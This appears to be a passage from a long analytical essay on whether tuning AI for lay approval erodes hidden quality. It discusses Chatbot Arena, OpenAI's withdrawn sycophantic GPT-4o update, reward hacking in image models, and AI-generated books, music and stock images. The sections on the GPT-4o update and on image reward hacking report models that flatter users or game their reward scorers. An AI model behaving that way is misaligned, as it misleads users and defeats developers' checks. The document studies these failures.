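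The case shows that a developer could successfully tune a model for lay voters. It is weaker evidence that this tuning damaged the model, because the disappointed users had a different version. To show that voters were missing something, someone would have had to ask experts, or the same voters after longer use, to judge the version that won the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 variants in a single month before the release. Developers could publish the best result and keep the others secret. The study covered about 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Cohere began the research after noticing that one of its models appeared in fewer comparisons than its competitors' models.

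Picking the best of 27 scores rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose all 27 variants are identical and each score has a 95 per cent margin of error of 27 points, as in one example from the dispute. The highest score will then be about 28 points too high on average, which wrongly predicts that its variant will win 54 per cent of comparisons with an equal model. If the variants differ, the developer also learns which one voters prefer. More votes will remove the part of that variant's lead that came from luck, but voters will still prefer it.

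In its reply to the paper, Arena calculated that testing 50 variants would raise the best score through luck by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that fresh votes would steadily remove this advantage. An 11-point lead means winning less than 52 per cent of the time. Arena said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as Arena's system had room for. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

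Arena added that helping developers identify their best models is good. That is true if the voters are good judges. Fresh votes measure lay judgement more accurately, but they do not change any gap between lay judgement and hidden quality.

Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all its data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the leaderboard.

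The objection is fair, and even without it, a higher win rate would not show that other qualities had suffered. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is better evidence on that question, because one of its reward models was trained on Arena votes and the researchers knew which answers were correct. Optimising for those votes made wrong answers more persuasive and barely improved accuracy, though the model may not have been given the passage.

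### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI says user ratings can favour agreeable answers, but it still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

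OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good before the release. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly identified as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose to rely on the favourable user results over the testers' impressions.

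The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

This case comes closest to the third premise of any involving a real product. OpenAI used lay approval in training, lay users approved of the result, and experts had doubts that turned out to be justified. The case is also consistent with Shapira and colleagues' analysis of raters who lean towards agreeable answers. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report a version trained without the new ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much those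 ratings contributed.

Users also soon noticed the problem. A person rating one answer may enjoy a compliment and only later notice that the model praises everything. In the economists' terms, sycophancy was partly an experience quality. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with faults that users eventually notice, but less so when somebody follows bad advice and never connects the consequences with the chatbot.

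### Pictures that score higher and look worse

Image generators give the clearest examples of a score rising while quality falls, but most of these examples show a gap between the reward model and lay viewers. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro on several rewards, separately and in combination. One was HPS, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. Training on it produced striking colours at first and then unrealistic, oversaturated pictures, and the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Rewarding the model for including the requested objects led to simpler scenes with the objects in the centre.

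Every reward also led to obvious structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the reward models could detect such faults, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had judged sound and one they had judged faulty. HPS gave the sound picture the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance. A widely used program for scoring attractiveness did so in 84.

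People had no such difficulty, since the labels came from human judgement. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the same problem at Krea, which makes image-generation tools. Its model learned to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs, which were obvious to people but often missed by AI judges. Both teams responded by adding a reward model specifically to detect structural faults. Hong and colleagues built theirs from about 200 example pictures, and it chose correctly in 161 of the 202 pairs.

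The damage was also less widespread than the worst pictures suggest. On a standard set of test requests, training on HPS raised Janus-Pro's average score for realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and its score for attractiveness from 0.38 to 0.61. Adding the check for faults raised realism to 0.58 but lowered attractiveness to 0.55. The model trained on predicted preference alone was therefore better on average than the original, which was weak, but less realistic than it could have been.

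In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the training method. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the image model makes a group of pictures for one request, and a reward model scores them. The method then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Four pictures with scores of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 therefore have the same effect on training as four with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When the pictures are almost equally good, the image model learns from tiny differences that may only be quirks of the reward model.

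In experiments by Wang and colleagues, one scoring program led to oversaturated pictures and another to unnaturally dark ones. Viewers are unlikely to have wanted both, so the problem lay in the programs. The researchers reduced the problem by having a reward model compare pictures in pairs and using each picture's share of wins as its reward. This changes how the proxy is used but adds no new information about hidden quality.

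### When someone asks for an ugly picture

A score that predicts average taste well can still be wrong for someone who wants something unusual. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested this with requests for pictures that most people would consider bad. They took 300 ordinary captions and had an AI model add qualities that a guide for human raters treats as undesirable, such as poor light, blurring or gloomy emotion. One altered caption described a red double-decker bus, barely visible in a dim street, that evoked loneliness and anxiety. Image models then made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version.

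The researchers gave several reward models both pictures and the altered request. They had used a large vision model to label which picture fitted the request better, and its labels agreed strongly with human verdicts when checked. HPSv3, a later version of HPS, chose the better-fitting picture only 38 per cent of the time. It scored the bright, conventional bus 14.56 and the gloomy one that the user had asked for 11.89. BLIP, an older program that matches pictures to captions, with no preference training, was right 97 per cent of the time.

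Preference training does not always have this effect. PickScore, which also learned from people's choices between pictures, was right 85 per cent of the time. A version of the image generator Flux trained partly on an HPS score did badly. In about 64 per cent of cases, its picture for the altered request fitted that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption. Google's Nano Banana could produce both conventionally beautiful and deliberately ugly pictures, so a developer does not have to choose between them.

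HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, compared with an average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that scoring programs like HPSv3 were trained mainly on photographs and AI images, so they may have learned little about paintings. The researchers argue that low scores could still make image models less likely to produce such styles.

They do not regard the results as a technical failure, because developers built these reward models to predict what people generally like. The people who checked the pairs could see which picture fitted the request. The program had in effect replaced one user's stated wish with an average viewer's preference, which can happen even if every viewer is an excellent judge.

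### The "AI look"

Averaging may also help explain why so many generated pictures look alike. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes the "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. It quotes Krea's explanation that developers concentrated on correctness, such as the right number of fingers and legible text, relied on the same few programs to score attractiveness, and combined the preferences of people with different tastes.

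Krea's example of mixed preferences is one user who loves fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. If each rates a picture in their favourite style at 10 and one in the other's style at 2, both pictures average 6. A smooth, inoffensive picture that both users rate at 7 has a higher average, so training on average ratings will favour it even though it is neither user's favourite. The same would happen if both users were trained artists, so the "AI look" is not in itself evidence that lay judges miss something.

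A model can also acquire narrow taste from its training data, before anyone rates its output. Many developers choose training pictures with the LAION Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive a picture is. Krea found that it strongly favoured women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit of the program, examined a collection of about 1.2 billion pictures selected partly by the program's scores. It found that the program disproportionately kept pictures whose captions mentioned women and removed those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. A model trained on such a collection starts with a bias that later ratings may reinforce.

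Krea's remedy was to train for a chosen taste. In July 2025 it released FLUX.1 Krea, based on an early version of Flux that its maker, Black Forest Labs, had not yet tuned for general appeal. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's account, fewer than a million carefully chosen examples were enough for large gains in the later stages of training. More data made the results more stable, but careful selection mattered most. Krea still considered large, varied data useful for anatomy, text and following instructions, where there is a right answer.

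*The Rise of Opinionated Models* compares Krea's new model with one from OpenAI on three scenes. OpenAI's followed one description more accurately, but its pictures were shinier, and the writer preferred Krea's. One viewer's opinion of three scenes is weaker evidence than Guo and colleagues' experiment, which found that Krea's version was the best of the Flux models they tested at producing unconventional pictures on request. They suggest this was either because it had less preference training to begin with or because Krea had trained it for a particular taste instead of a general one.

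Lay approval does not seem to have suffered. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that in human preference tests the model did better than earlier freely downloadable models and about as well as the company's commercial model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. The company had an interest in a good result and gives no figures. But if it is right, developers had settled on the "AI look" when other styles would have been equally popular.

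For its later model, Krea 2, the company relied even more on selection by people who know the work. It kept AI-generated pictures out of the first stage of training because even a small share of them biased the results. It used automatic quality scores only to discard extremely poor pictures, then collected a small set of attractive ones by hand for fine-tuning. Human comparisons came only from its own staff, who knew the model's weaknesses. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that the part of the system that expands users' short requests tended to settle into a single safe style that scored well. They added a reward for variety, and when they tried to phase it out during training, the pictures quickly became more alike again.

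## Generated books, music and images on sale

A market might correct mistakes that a vote on Chatbot Arena does not. People who buy a novel pay for it, may spend hours reading it and can warn others afterwards, while Arena visitors lose nothing if they vote for the worse answer. Sales records also cover far more works than any reading experiment. But they show only how buyers behaved, and none of the main studies asked expert judges to assess the works on sale.

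### The flood of new e-books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon's search pages to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories. Monthly releases stayed at around 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022, then climbed to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Peak monthly releases of travel books were about nine times as high in 2025 as in 2022, while education and teaching did not grow. US copyright registrations show no comparable surge up to 2024, which suggests that most of the extra books were self-published through Amazon.

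The two economists also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It found almost none in books released before 2023. The share of new books with some AI text then rose to 30 per cent in 2023 and 45 per cent in 2024, and passed 60 per cent during 2025. The release figures are a rough check on the detector. If AI accounted for the whole increase from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month, 67 per cent of the books released in late 2025 would contain AI text, which is close to what Pangram found.

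Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted customer ratings, which closely track sales in a separate set of data. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they recorded the number of ratings in February and April 2026, worked out how quickly books of each age were gaining them, and projected every book's total to six years after its release. The growth rates for older books come from titles that appeared before AI writing was common, so the projection overstates the totals for generated books if they lose readers sooner than other books do.

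Even so, AI books did badly. In the sample that Pangram checked, human-written books had an average of 82 ratings and books with AI text had six. In the projected totals, after allowing for category and month of release, AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings. They also had worse sales ranks, so the gap is not just a result of their readers being less likely to leave ratings. Their average star rating was about 0.2 lower. The popularity of human-written books hardly changed over the six years, but the average new book became less popular because AI books made up a growing share of releases.

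Much of the gap reflects who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, Reimers and Waldfogel followed more than 6,000 authors from book to book. AI text appeared in over 40 per cent of the books by authors who first published after 2022, but in only about 10 per cent of those by authors already active by then. Among the established authors, the less successful ones used it more. In 2023, books with AI text received 89 per cent fewer projected ratings than other books, but only 35 per cent fewer than the same author's books without it. This same-author gap shrank over the next two years. Authors' growing experience with AI did not explain the change, so better models probably did.

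These results seem to conflict with the blind tests, in which general readers slightly preferred prompted AI passages to those of trained writers. The test passages were at most 450 words long, though, which is too short for a plot to become incoherent. The AI also followed detailed briefs, which few people generating travel guides are likely to have written. New authors lack a following whether or not they use AI, so poor sales do not reflect only the quality of the prose.

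### Gains for buyers, and how the estimates shrank

Readers are not necessarily worse off when the average quality of new books falls. Suppose a category has 1,000 new books a month and 100 of them are worth reading. If another 2,000 books arrive and 60 of them are worth reading, the share worth reading falls from 10 to about 5 per cent, but readers have 160 good books to choose from instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel found something similar. The 200 most popular new books in each category and month were no more popular than the top 200 had been before, but the 500th or 1,000th most popular book had more readers than the book at the same rank used to have.

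They estimated the benefit as consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. Their model infers how much people value each book from how many people use it. In its simplest form, surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + S),

where S is a sum over all the books on offer, to which popular books contribute more. If human-written books contribute 1 and AI books add 0.1, surplus rises from 0.693 to 0.742, or about 7 per cent. The full model also allows for the fact that two books are closer substitutes for each other than either is for doing something else.

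In the first version of their paper, in January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI-assisted production could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, which circulates the paper, gives much smaller figures, and those in the May 2026 revision are smaller still.

| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
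|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Book production with and without language models, in the long run | +25% to +50% |
| NBER summary, May 2026 | Books of 2023–25 with books of 2020–22 | About +5%, or +10% at the peak rate of release |
| Revision, May 2026 | All new books with only those that contain no AI text | +0.44% in 2023, +3.26% in 2024, +7.23% in 2025 |

The figures come from different comparisons, so they are not successive measurements of one quantity. The NBER summary also reports a 13 per cent drop in surplus for a scenario in which quality fell as it did but the number of books stayed the same. In the May revision, the gain for 2025 ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. The abstract of the newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes the gain only as modest.

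The method in the May revision could not have shown a loss, because any AI book that somebody uses adds to S and the calculation holds everything else fixed. It does not subtract the time readers spend sorting through bad books, or the disappointment of buyers who regret a purchase. It also assumes that human authors would have written the same books without competition from AI. The evidence supports that assumption reasonably well, since authors active before 2023 went on to publish more.

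The paper's definition of quality is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in hidden quality. In a footnote, Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as "whatever induces people to buy books". That is sensible for economists measuring benefits to consumers, but it equates quality with appeal. The study would count a novel as excellent if its buyers loved it, even if every editor who read it was dismayed. The newest version's title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which describes the main measure better.

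Star ratings come a little closer, because people usually give them after reading and can mark down a book whose ending makes no sense. But the raters are still mostly lay readers, and they had already decided the book looked worth buying. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge that critical esteem is a separate question. They think the lack of change among the most popular books suggests a limit to what language models can do for elite writing. But buyers also determined which books were most popular, so this is weak evidence of what critics would think.

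### AI text in self-published novels

Chakrabarty, who led the blind tests with MFA-trained writers, has since studied sales of novels with Liu and other colleagues. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romances and thrillers, that went on sale at Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers excluded titles that had essentially never sold, which left 14,419 books. They obtained daily sales of these books from one of the five largest publishers, which tracks about 95 per cent of e-book purchases on Amazon, and ran the whole text of each book through Pangram, one chapter at a time. None of the books included a statement on whether they contained AI text.

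The researchers counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. To compare books of different ages fairly, they added up each book's sales through the first 90 days after release, including any advance orders.

| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of launch sales | Share of launch revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
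| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

The proportion of AI books is much lower here than in Reimers and Waldfogel's study, which counted books with any detected AI text, included books that hardly anyone bought, and covered non-fiction, where AI is more common.

Books with substantial AI text sold less than their numbers would suggest, but by the second quarter of 2026 they made up about 20 per cent of the sales that the researchers observed, up from almost nothing in early 2023. This does not mean they had caught up with human-written books, because the 12.1 per cent covers launches over the whole period, including the early months when few such books existed, whereas the 20 per cent covers a single quarter after their share of new releases had risen. The sample also contains no books from before 2023, so the share of books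 with substantial AI text in all the fiction Amazon sold that quarter must have been smaller.

A few generated books sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, and the eight books of the highest-earning author name brought in $1.7 million, before Amazon took its share. Near the end of the period, books with substantial AI text made up 31 per cent of the titles entering the researchers' lists of top sellers in each genre. Generated books therefore do not reliably sell poorly to lay buyers, at least when nobody tells the buyers which books are generated.

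Chakrabarty and colleagues also conclude that AI books are diluting the market, meaning that the number of titles is growing faster than readers' spending on them. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample grew 38-fold and the number selling in a given quarter grew 19-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. These multiples exaggerate the change because the sample starts from nothing in January 2023. Even at a constant rate of release, the number of books would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters. Books also tend to sell best when they first come out, so revenue per title would probably have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

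The comparison of launches avoids that problem. Revenue per book was higher for titles released in 2024 than for those released in 2023, but by 2025 it had fallen below the 2023 level. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books without AI text, so weak AI books pulling down the average cannot fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived latest and was least common, and where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that AI, rather than a general slump, caused the decline elsewhere. But a single genre can become fashionable for other reasons, and they describe their evidence as associations.

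Falling income for human authors does not show that books got worse, because two equally good novels that split the same readers will each earn less than either would alone. The loss is still a serious matter for the authors, and for the courts deciding whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books.

### Borrowed phrases

One part of the novel study measures the writing without relying on buyers' opinions. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the internet. They then calculated the share of each book made up of such expressions. One example from an AI book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture", a simile similar to the one about weeks that stretched like overcooked spaghetti.

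Among the 200 highest-earning books in each group, these borrowed expressions made up 41.6 per cent of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.2 per cent in books with none. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, the figure was 19.1 per cent. Prize juries are a kind of expert judge, so this is some evidence that the expert and lay markets favour different prose. But most of the gap is between the prize novels and self-published bestsellers in general, and AI adds comparatively little to it. The prize novels also differ in genre and usually have professional editors, which may explain part of the gap.

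Among the AI bestsellers, books that earned more had more borrowed phrasing, with an extra 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in revenue. The researchers detected no relationship among the human-written bestsellers. The third premise predicts this pattern if borrowed phrasing is a fault that lay readers enjoy. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The researchers also warn that distinctive wording does not imply literary quality. A phrase that occurs in four old books may be a good line, or it may be a stock image that thriller writers often use.

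### Reviews that suspect AI

If buyers discover faults after reading, their reviews could warn the next buyer. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, from generative AI to gardening. An AI model scored how strongly each of the 863 one- to three-star reviews suggested that the book was AI-generated, rather than just about AI. A second model gave almost the same scores on that question.

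Reviewers raised the suspicion in about 4.4 per cent of these critical reviews. The rate was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came next with 5.7 per cent, ahead of computer security and programming. Gardening has nothing to do with AI, so the topic is unlikely to have prompted the suspicion. Some of these reviewers had noticed pictures that looked generated, or could find no sign that the author existed.

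Dibia found that some reviewers use "AI-generated" as an insult for writing they consider generic. In other cases, several people independently cited concrete evidence about the same book, such as ChatGPT responses left in the text. Reviews that suspected AI complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviews did. This suggests that lay buyers notice padding and poor layout, two of the faults that professional copy-editors marked in the study of slop. Nobody checked who had written the books, so the reviews do not show that the suspicions were correct.

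Even accurate warnings may have little effect on shoppers. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, yet it averaged 4.1 stars, so a shopper who looked only at the average would think it was well liked. Dibia deliberately collected the harshest and most helpful reviews, so the percentages do not show how common suspicion is among readers in general.

### Songs that few people play

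Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*, reports that AI-generated tracks passed half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer for the first time in July 2026, but hardly affected what people played. This seems to show the public rejecting AI music, and it would suggest that listeners have excellent judgement if uploads and plays measured supply and demand in an open market.

But Deezer does not give AI music an equal chance. It began detecting and labelling AI tracks in 2025, and it excludes them from its automatic recommendations and staff-compiled playlists. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October 2026. Deezer also planned to let users hide AI music from their search results before the end of the year.

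AI songs could get a small share of plays even if listeners liked them exactly as much as human ones. Suppose AI songs make up half of uploads, but recommendations and staff playlists account for 60 per cent of plays and include none of them. Listeners choose the other 40 per cent themselves, and 19 times out of 20 they choose an artist they already know. AI songs then compete for the remaining 2 per cent of plays. If they win half of those, they get 1 per cent of all listening, but that low share would not show that listeners were discerning.

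Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of plays is also misleading. AI tracks that make up half of a day's uploads are a much smaller share of the full catalogue, which includes decades of recorded music, and most songs by unknown human musicians presumably get few plays too. A fairer test would recommend AI and human songs by unknown artists equally often, without labels, and count how many listeners finished or saved each song.

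Fraud also distorts the figures, because people can upload generated songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. Even a small share of plays then overstates how much people are listening. Belfiore reports that Deezer announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for several months. Those deletions will make the remaining AI songs look more popular on average, even if they gain no listeners.

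Deezer's data suggest that some of its users have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74 per cent of streaming users believe they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while the company's records indicate that 57 per cent of people have some. If both figures described the same group, at least 31 per cent would be mistaken, but they probably do not, since the survey covered 9,000 people in eight countries and the records cover Deezer's users.

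Adding a song to a playlist is a better sign of approval than playing it once. But the figure doesn't show how many songs were involved, so a playlist of 300 songs with one generated track would count. Listeners can also mistake a song's origin without misjudging its quality. Most people in the survey did care about origin. Eighty per cent wanted labels on AI music, and 60 per cent wanted fully generated tracks kept out of the main charts.

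Deezer licenses its detection technology to other organisations, so it benefits if people regard AI music as a large problem that software can identify. Spotify is also trying to hold back AI songs, according to the German article *KI-Songs fluten Spotify und Deezer* (2026). Where a service limits how often people come across AI songs, play counts reflect its decisions as well as listeners' taste.

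### A natural experiment with stock images

The market for stock images gives better evidence about cause and effect. Businesses, bloggers and journalists pay for a subscription that lets them use a set number of pictures, all at the same price. In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image sites began to accept AI-generated pictures, except those that showed real brands, which it excluded because of copyright concerns. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) used the branded pictures as a control group.

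Goldberg and Lam compare changes in uploads rather than levels. If monthly uploads in an unbranded subject such as "tennis ball" rose from 100 to 180, while uploads in a branded subject such as "Starbucks" rose from 100 to 110, they would attribute 70 of the extra uploads to AI and the other ten to whatever affected both subjects. They applied this method to 1,841 search terms and about 3.3 million pictures. The two kinds of subject had followed similar trends before the change. The comparison could still be wrong if artists switched from unbranded to branded pictures, since AI would then have affected the control group too.

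The number of artists active each month rose by 88 per cent, but the number who worked without AI fell by about 23 per cent. Monthly uploads rose by 78 per cent, even though uploads of pictures made without AI fell by about 800. Total sales rose by 39 per cent, while sales of pictures made without AI fell substantially. Buyers were therefore choosing generated pictures instead of human ones, and more people were buying pictures. The site required artists to label AI pictures, so buyers knew when a work was generated, unlike the readers of the self-published novels.

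Goldberg and Lam also found that the quality of new pictures rose by about 2 per cent. They used one program to convert each picture into 1,046 numbers describing its content and appearance. They then trained a second program to predict from those numbers whether a picture had sold, using only data from before the site accepted AI images. Their measure of quality was the predicted chance of a sale. Given one picture that had sold and one that had not, the second program would score the sold one higher about 72 per cent of the time.

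A higher score therefore means that a picture resembles what buyers used to choose. Like the number of ratings for a book, it measures appeal. It may not measure appeal well for generated pictures, because the program was trained on pictures made before AI images were allowed and had little opportunity to learn that buyers avoid hands with six fingers. Extremal Goodhart effects occur in this situation. The actual sales are stronger evidence than the predicted ones.

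Goldberg and Lam found that variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent, measured by how far each new picture was from the average older picture on the same subject. This rise is compatible with the complaint that generated pictures all look alike, because a thousand glossy pictures with the same blurred background could all be far from the old average and close to one another. Measuring the distances between the new pictures would distinguish real variety from a new uniform style.

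The quality of non-AI pictures by artists who stayed on the site also rose, and Goldberg and Lam infer that weaker artists were leaving. If so, competition from AI removed the work that buyers already liked least. Human artists fared better in pictures of people, where the law requires the subject's permission, than in other subjects. In some of the smallest markets, almost all new work was eventually made using AI.

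A stock image is mostly a search good, because the buyer can see whether it suits an article before using it. The apparent success of the stock image market is therefore weaker evidence that buyers can judge generated novels, and much weaker evidence that they can judge translations.

### Fit with the second and third premises

The second premise, that lay buyers do most of the selecting, fits self-published books best. Amazon lets people list a book at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. It requires authors to disclose AI-generated content to it but does not tell customers, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. Traditional publishers still filter books, though imperfectly. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it.

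The premise fits music and images less well, because Deezer decides which songs to recommend and the stock-image site has people check every submission for technical quality and originality before buyers see it. None of these studies shows that sales records are used to train the models. The selection they document affects which works and sellers succeed, so any loss of hidden quality need not build up from one model to the next.

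The decline of the average e-book does not support the third premise, which concerns qualities that suffer because buyers fail to reward them. Here, the new books drew fewer readers and lower ratings from the buyers themselves. The narrowing gap between AI and human books is more relevant, because it shows AI books gaining approval over time. It is unknown whether the qualities that buyers fail to reward also improved. Editors could find out by reading a random selection of AI novels from 2023 and 2025 without knowing their dates or sales figures. If the later books sold better but the editors liked them no more, the market would be behaving as the premise predicts.

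## Other causes of falling quality in content markets

Quality in a content market can fall for at least four reasons other than optimising past what lay judges can assess. Each should leave a different pattern in the data, and those patterns can help explain older declines, such as those from search spam and clickbait.

### Adverse selection and cheap entry

In adverse selection, sellers know how good their products are and buyers do not. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) imagines used cars whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so every car sells at the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is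 worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the better of those cars leave the market too, and the average car on offer is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

A large influx of cheap products can start this process in a market that was working. Suppose an author needs $6 a copy to write a careful gardening manual and $1 to generate a careless one, and that buyers would pay $8 for the careful manual and $2 for the careless one if they could tell them apart. When 80 per cent of manuals are careful, buyers will pay up to $6.80 for one they cannot assess, and careful authors stay. If generated manuals reduce that share to 50 per cent, buyers will pay only $5, so the careful authors leave and the price falls to $2.

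Akerlof's buyers cannot judge the quality of individual goods, but they know the average and pay accordingly, whereas the third premise requires buyers who remain satisfied as hidden quality falls. Adverse selection should therefore lower prices and sales, make buyers distrustful and drive out good sellers. It does not seem to explain the main changes in e-books or stock images, since established authors published more after 2022 and the stock-image site's total sales rose.

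When entering a market costs little, an influx of weaker work can lower average quality even if good sellers stay and their work is as good as before. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, estimate that sites consisting mostly of AI-generated text rose from 2.0 per cent of websites in late 2022 to 20.9 per cent in early 2026. They consider these figures lower bounds because their detector misses text from many of the newest models. This estimate does not measure quality, but *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes a manual check of the most common sites in two collections of South Slavic web text. The checkers removed 1 per cent of the texts collected in 2021 and 2022 as low-quality, and about 15 times that share of those collected in 2024. Neither study shows whether the best websites got worse.

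### Fraud and advertising

Streaming services divide a limited pool of royalties according to play counts, so anyone who fakes plays takes money from other musicians. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, explains that fraudsters used to have bots play a few tracks over and over. This was easy to spot, because unknown songs suddenly had millions of plays. Now they can upload vast numbers of generated songs and have bots play each one a few thousand times. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, allegedly collected more than $10 million this way from hundreds of thousands of songs. Deezer has responded by paying much less for plays beyond the first 1,000 from any one user.

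The fraudster does not need anyone to like the songs, so human judgement has no influence on their quality. The same is true of some websites. A study by He and Govindan found 32 almost identical sites full of generated articles, with no adverts or commission links. All of them linked to sites in a Russian network whose customers pay for such links to improve their search rankings, so the articles apparently exist to influence search engines.

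Advertising revenue depends on people choosing to visit a site, but a visit can earn money whether or not the visitor is satisfied. Suppose a site earns one cent per visit. One article attracts 1,000 people and satisfies 800 of them, while another attracts 1,500 and satisfies 300. The first earns $10 and the second $15. The site has a financial reason to satisfy readers only if satisfied readers come back or recommend it to others.

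Many generated sites seem not to rely on returning readers. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1 per cent of sites made mostly of AI text, compared with 8.6 per cent of other sites. A group of 18 sites that sent their advertising income to the same account had published more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. The researchers infer that such sites earn their money from one-off visits, although they did not measure how often readers returned.

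### Telling the mechanisms apart

The table shows how each mechanism should affect people's opinions of a product after they have used it, and the ratings of experts who do not know who made it or when.

| Mechanism | Lay approval after use | Blind expert ratings | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | Falls, as buyers expected | Fall | Lower prices, fewer sales, good sellers leaving |
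| Cheap entry | Falls on average, but not for the most popular works | Fall on average, but not for the best works | Many new sellers, little change in the work of established ones |
| Fraud and ranking manipulation | Falls if people come across the works at all | Fall | Plays or rankings rise without other signs of human interest |
| Advertising funding | Falls, even as clicks rise | Fall | Visitors leave quickly and seldom return |
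| Optimisation past lay judges | Stays level or rises | Fall | The decline also affects established sellers and popular works |

Expert ratings can fall under all five mechanisms, and several can operate at once, so an expert's complaint that the web or the bookshop has filled with rubbish does not show which are responsible. Lay approval is more informative, but researchers have to measure it by asking people, because fraud and advertising can raise plays or clicks while approval falls. If approval rises while expert ratings stay level, that would fit the milder form of the third premise.

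### Search results

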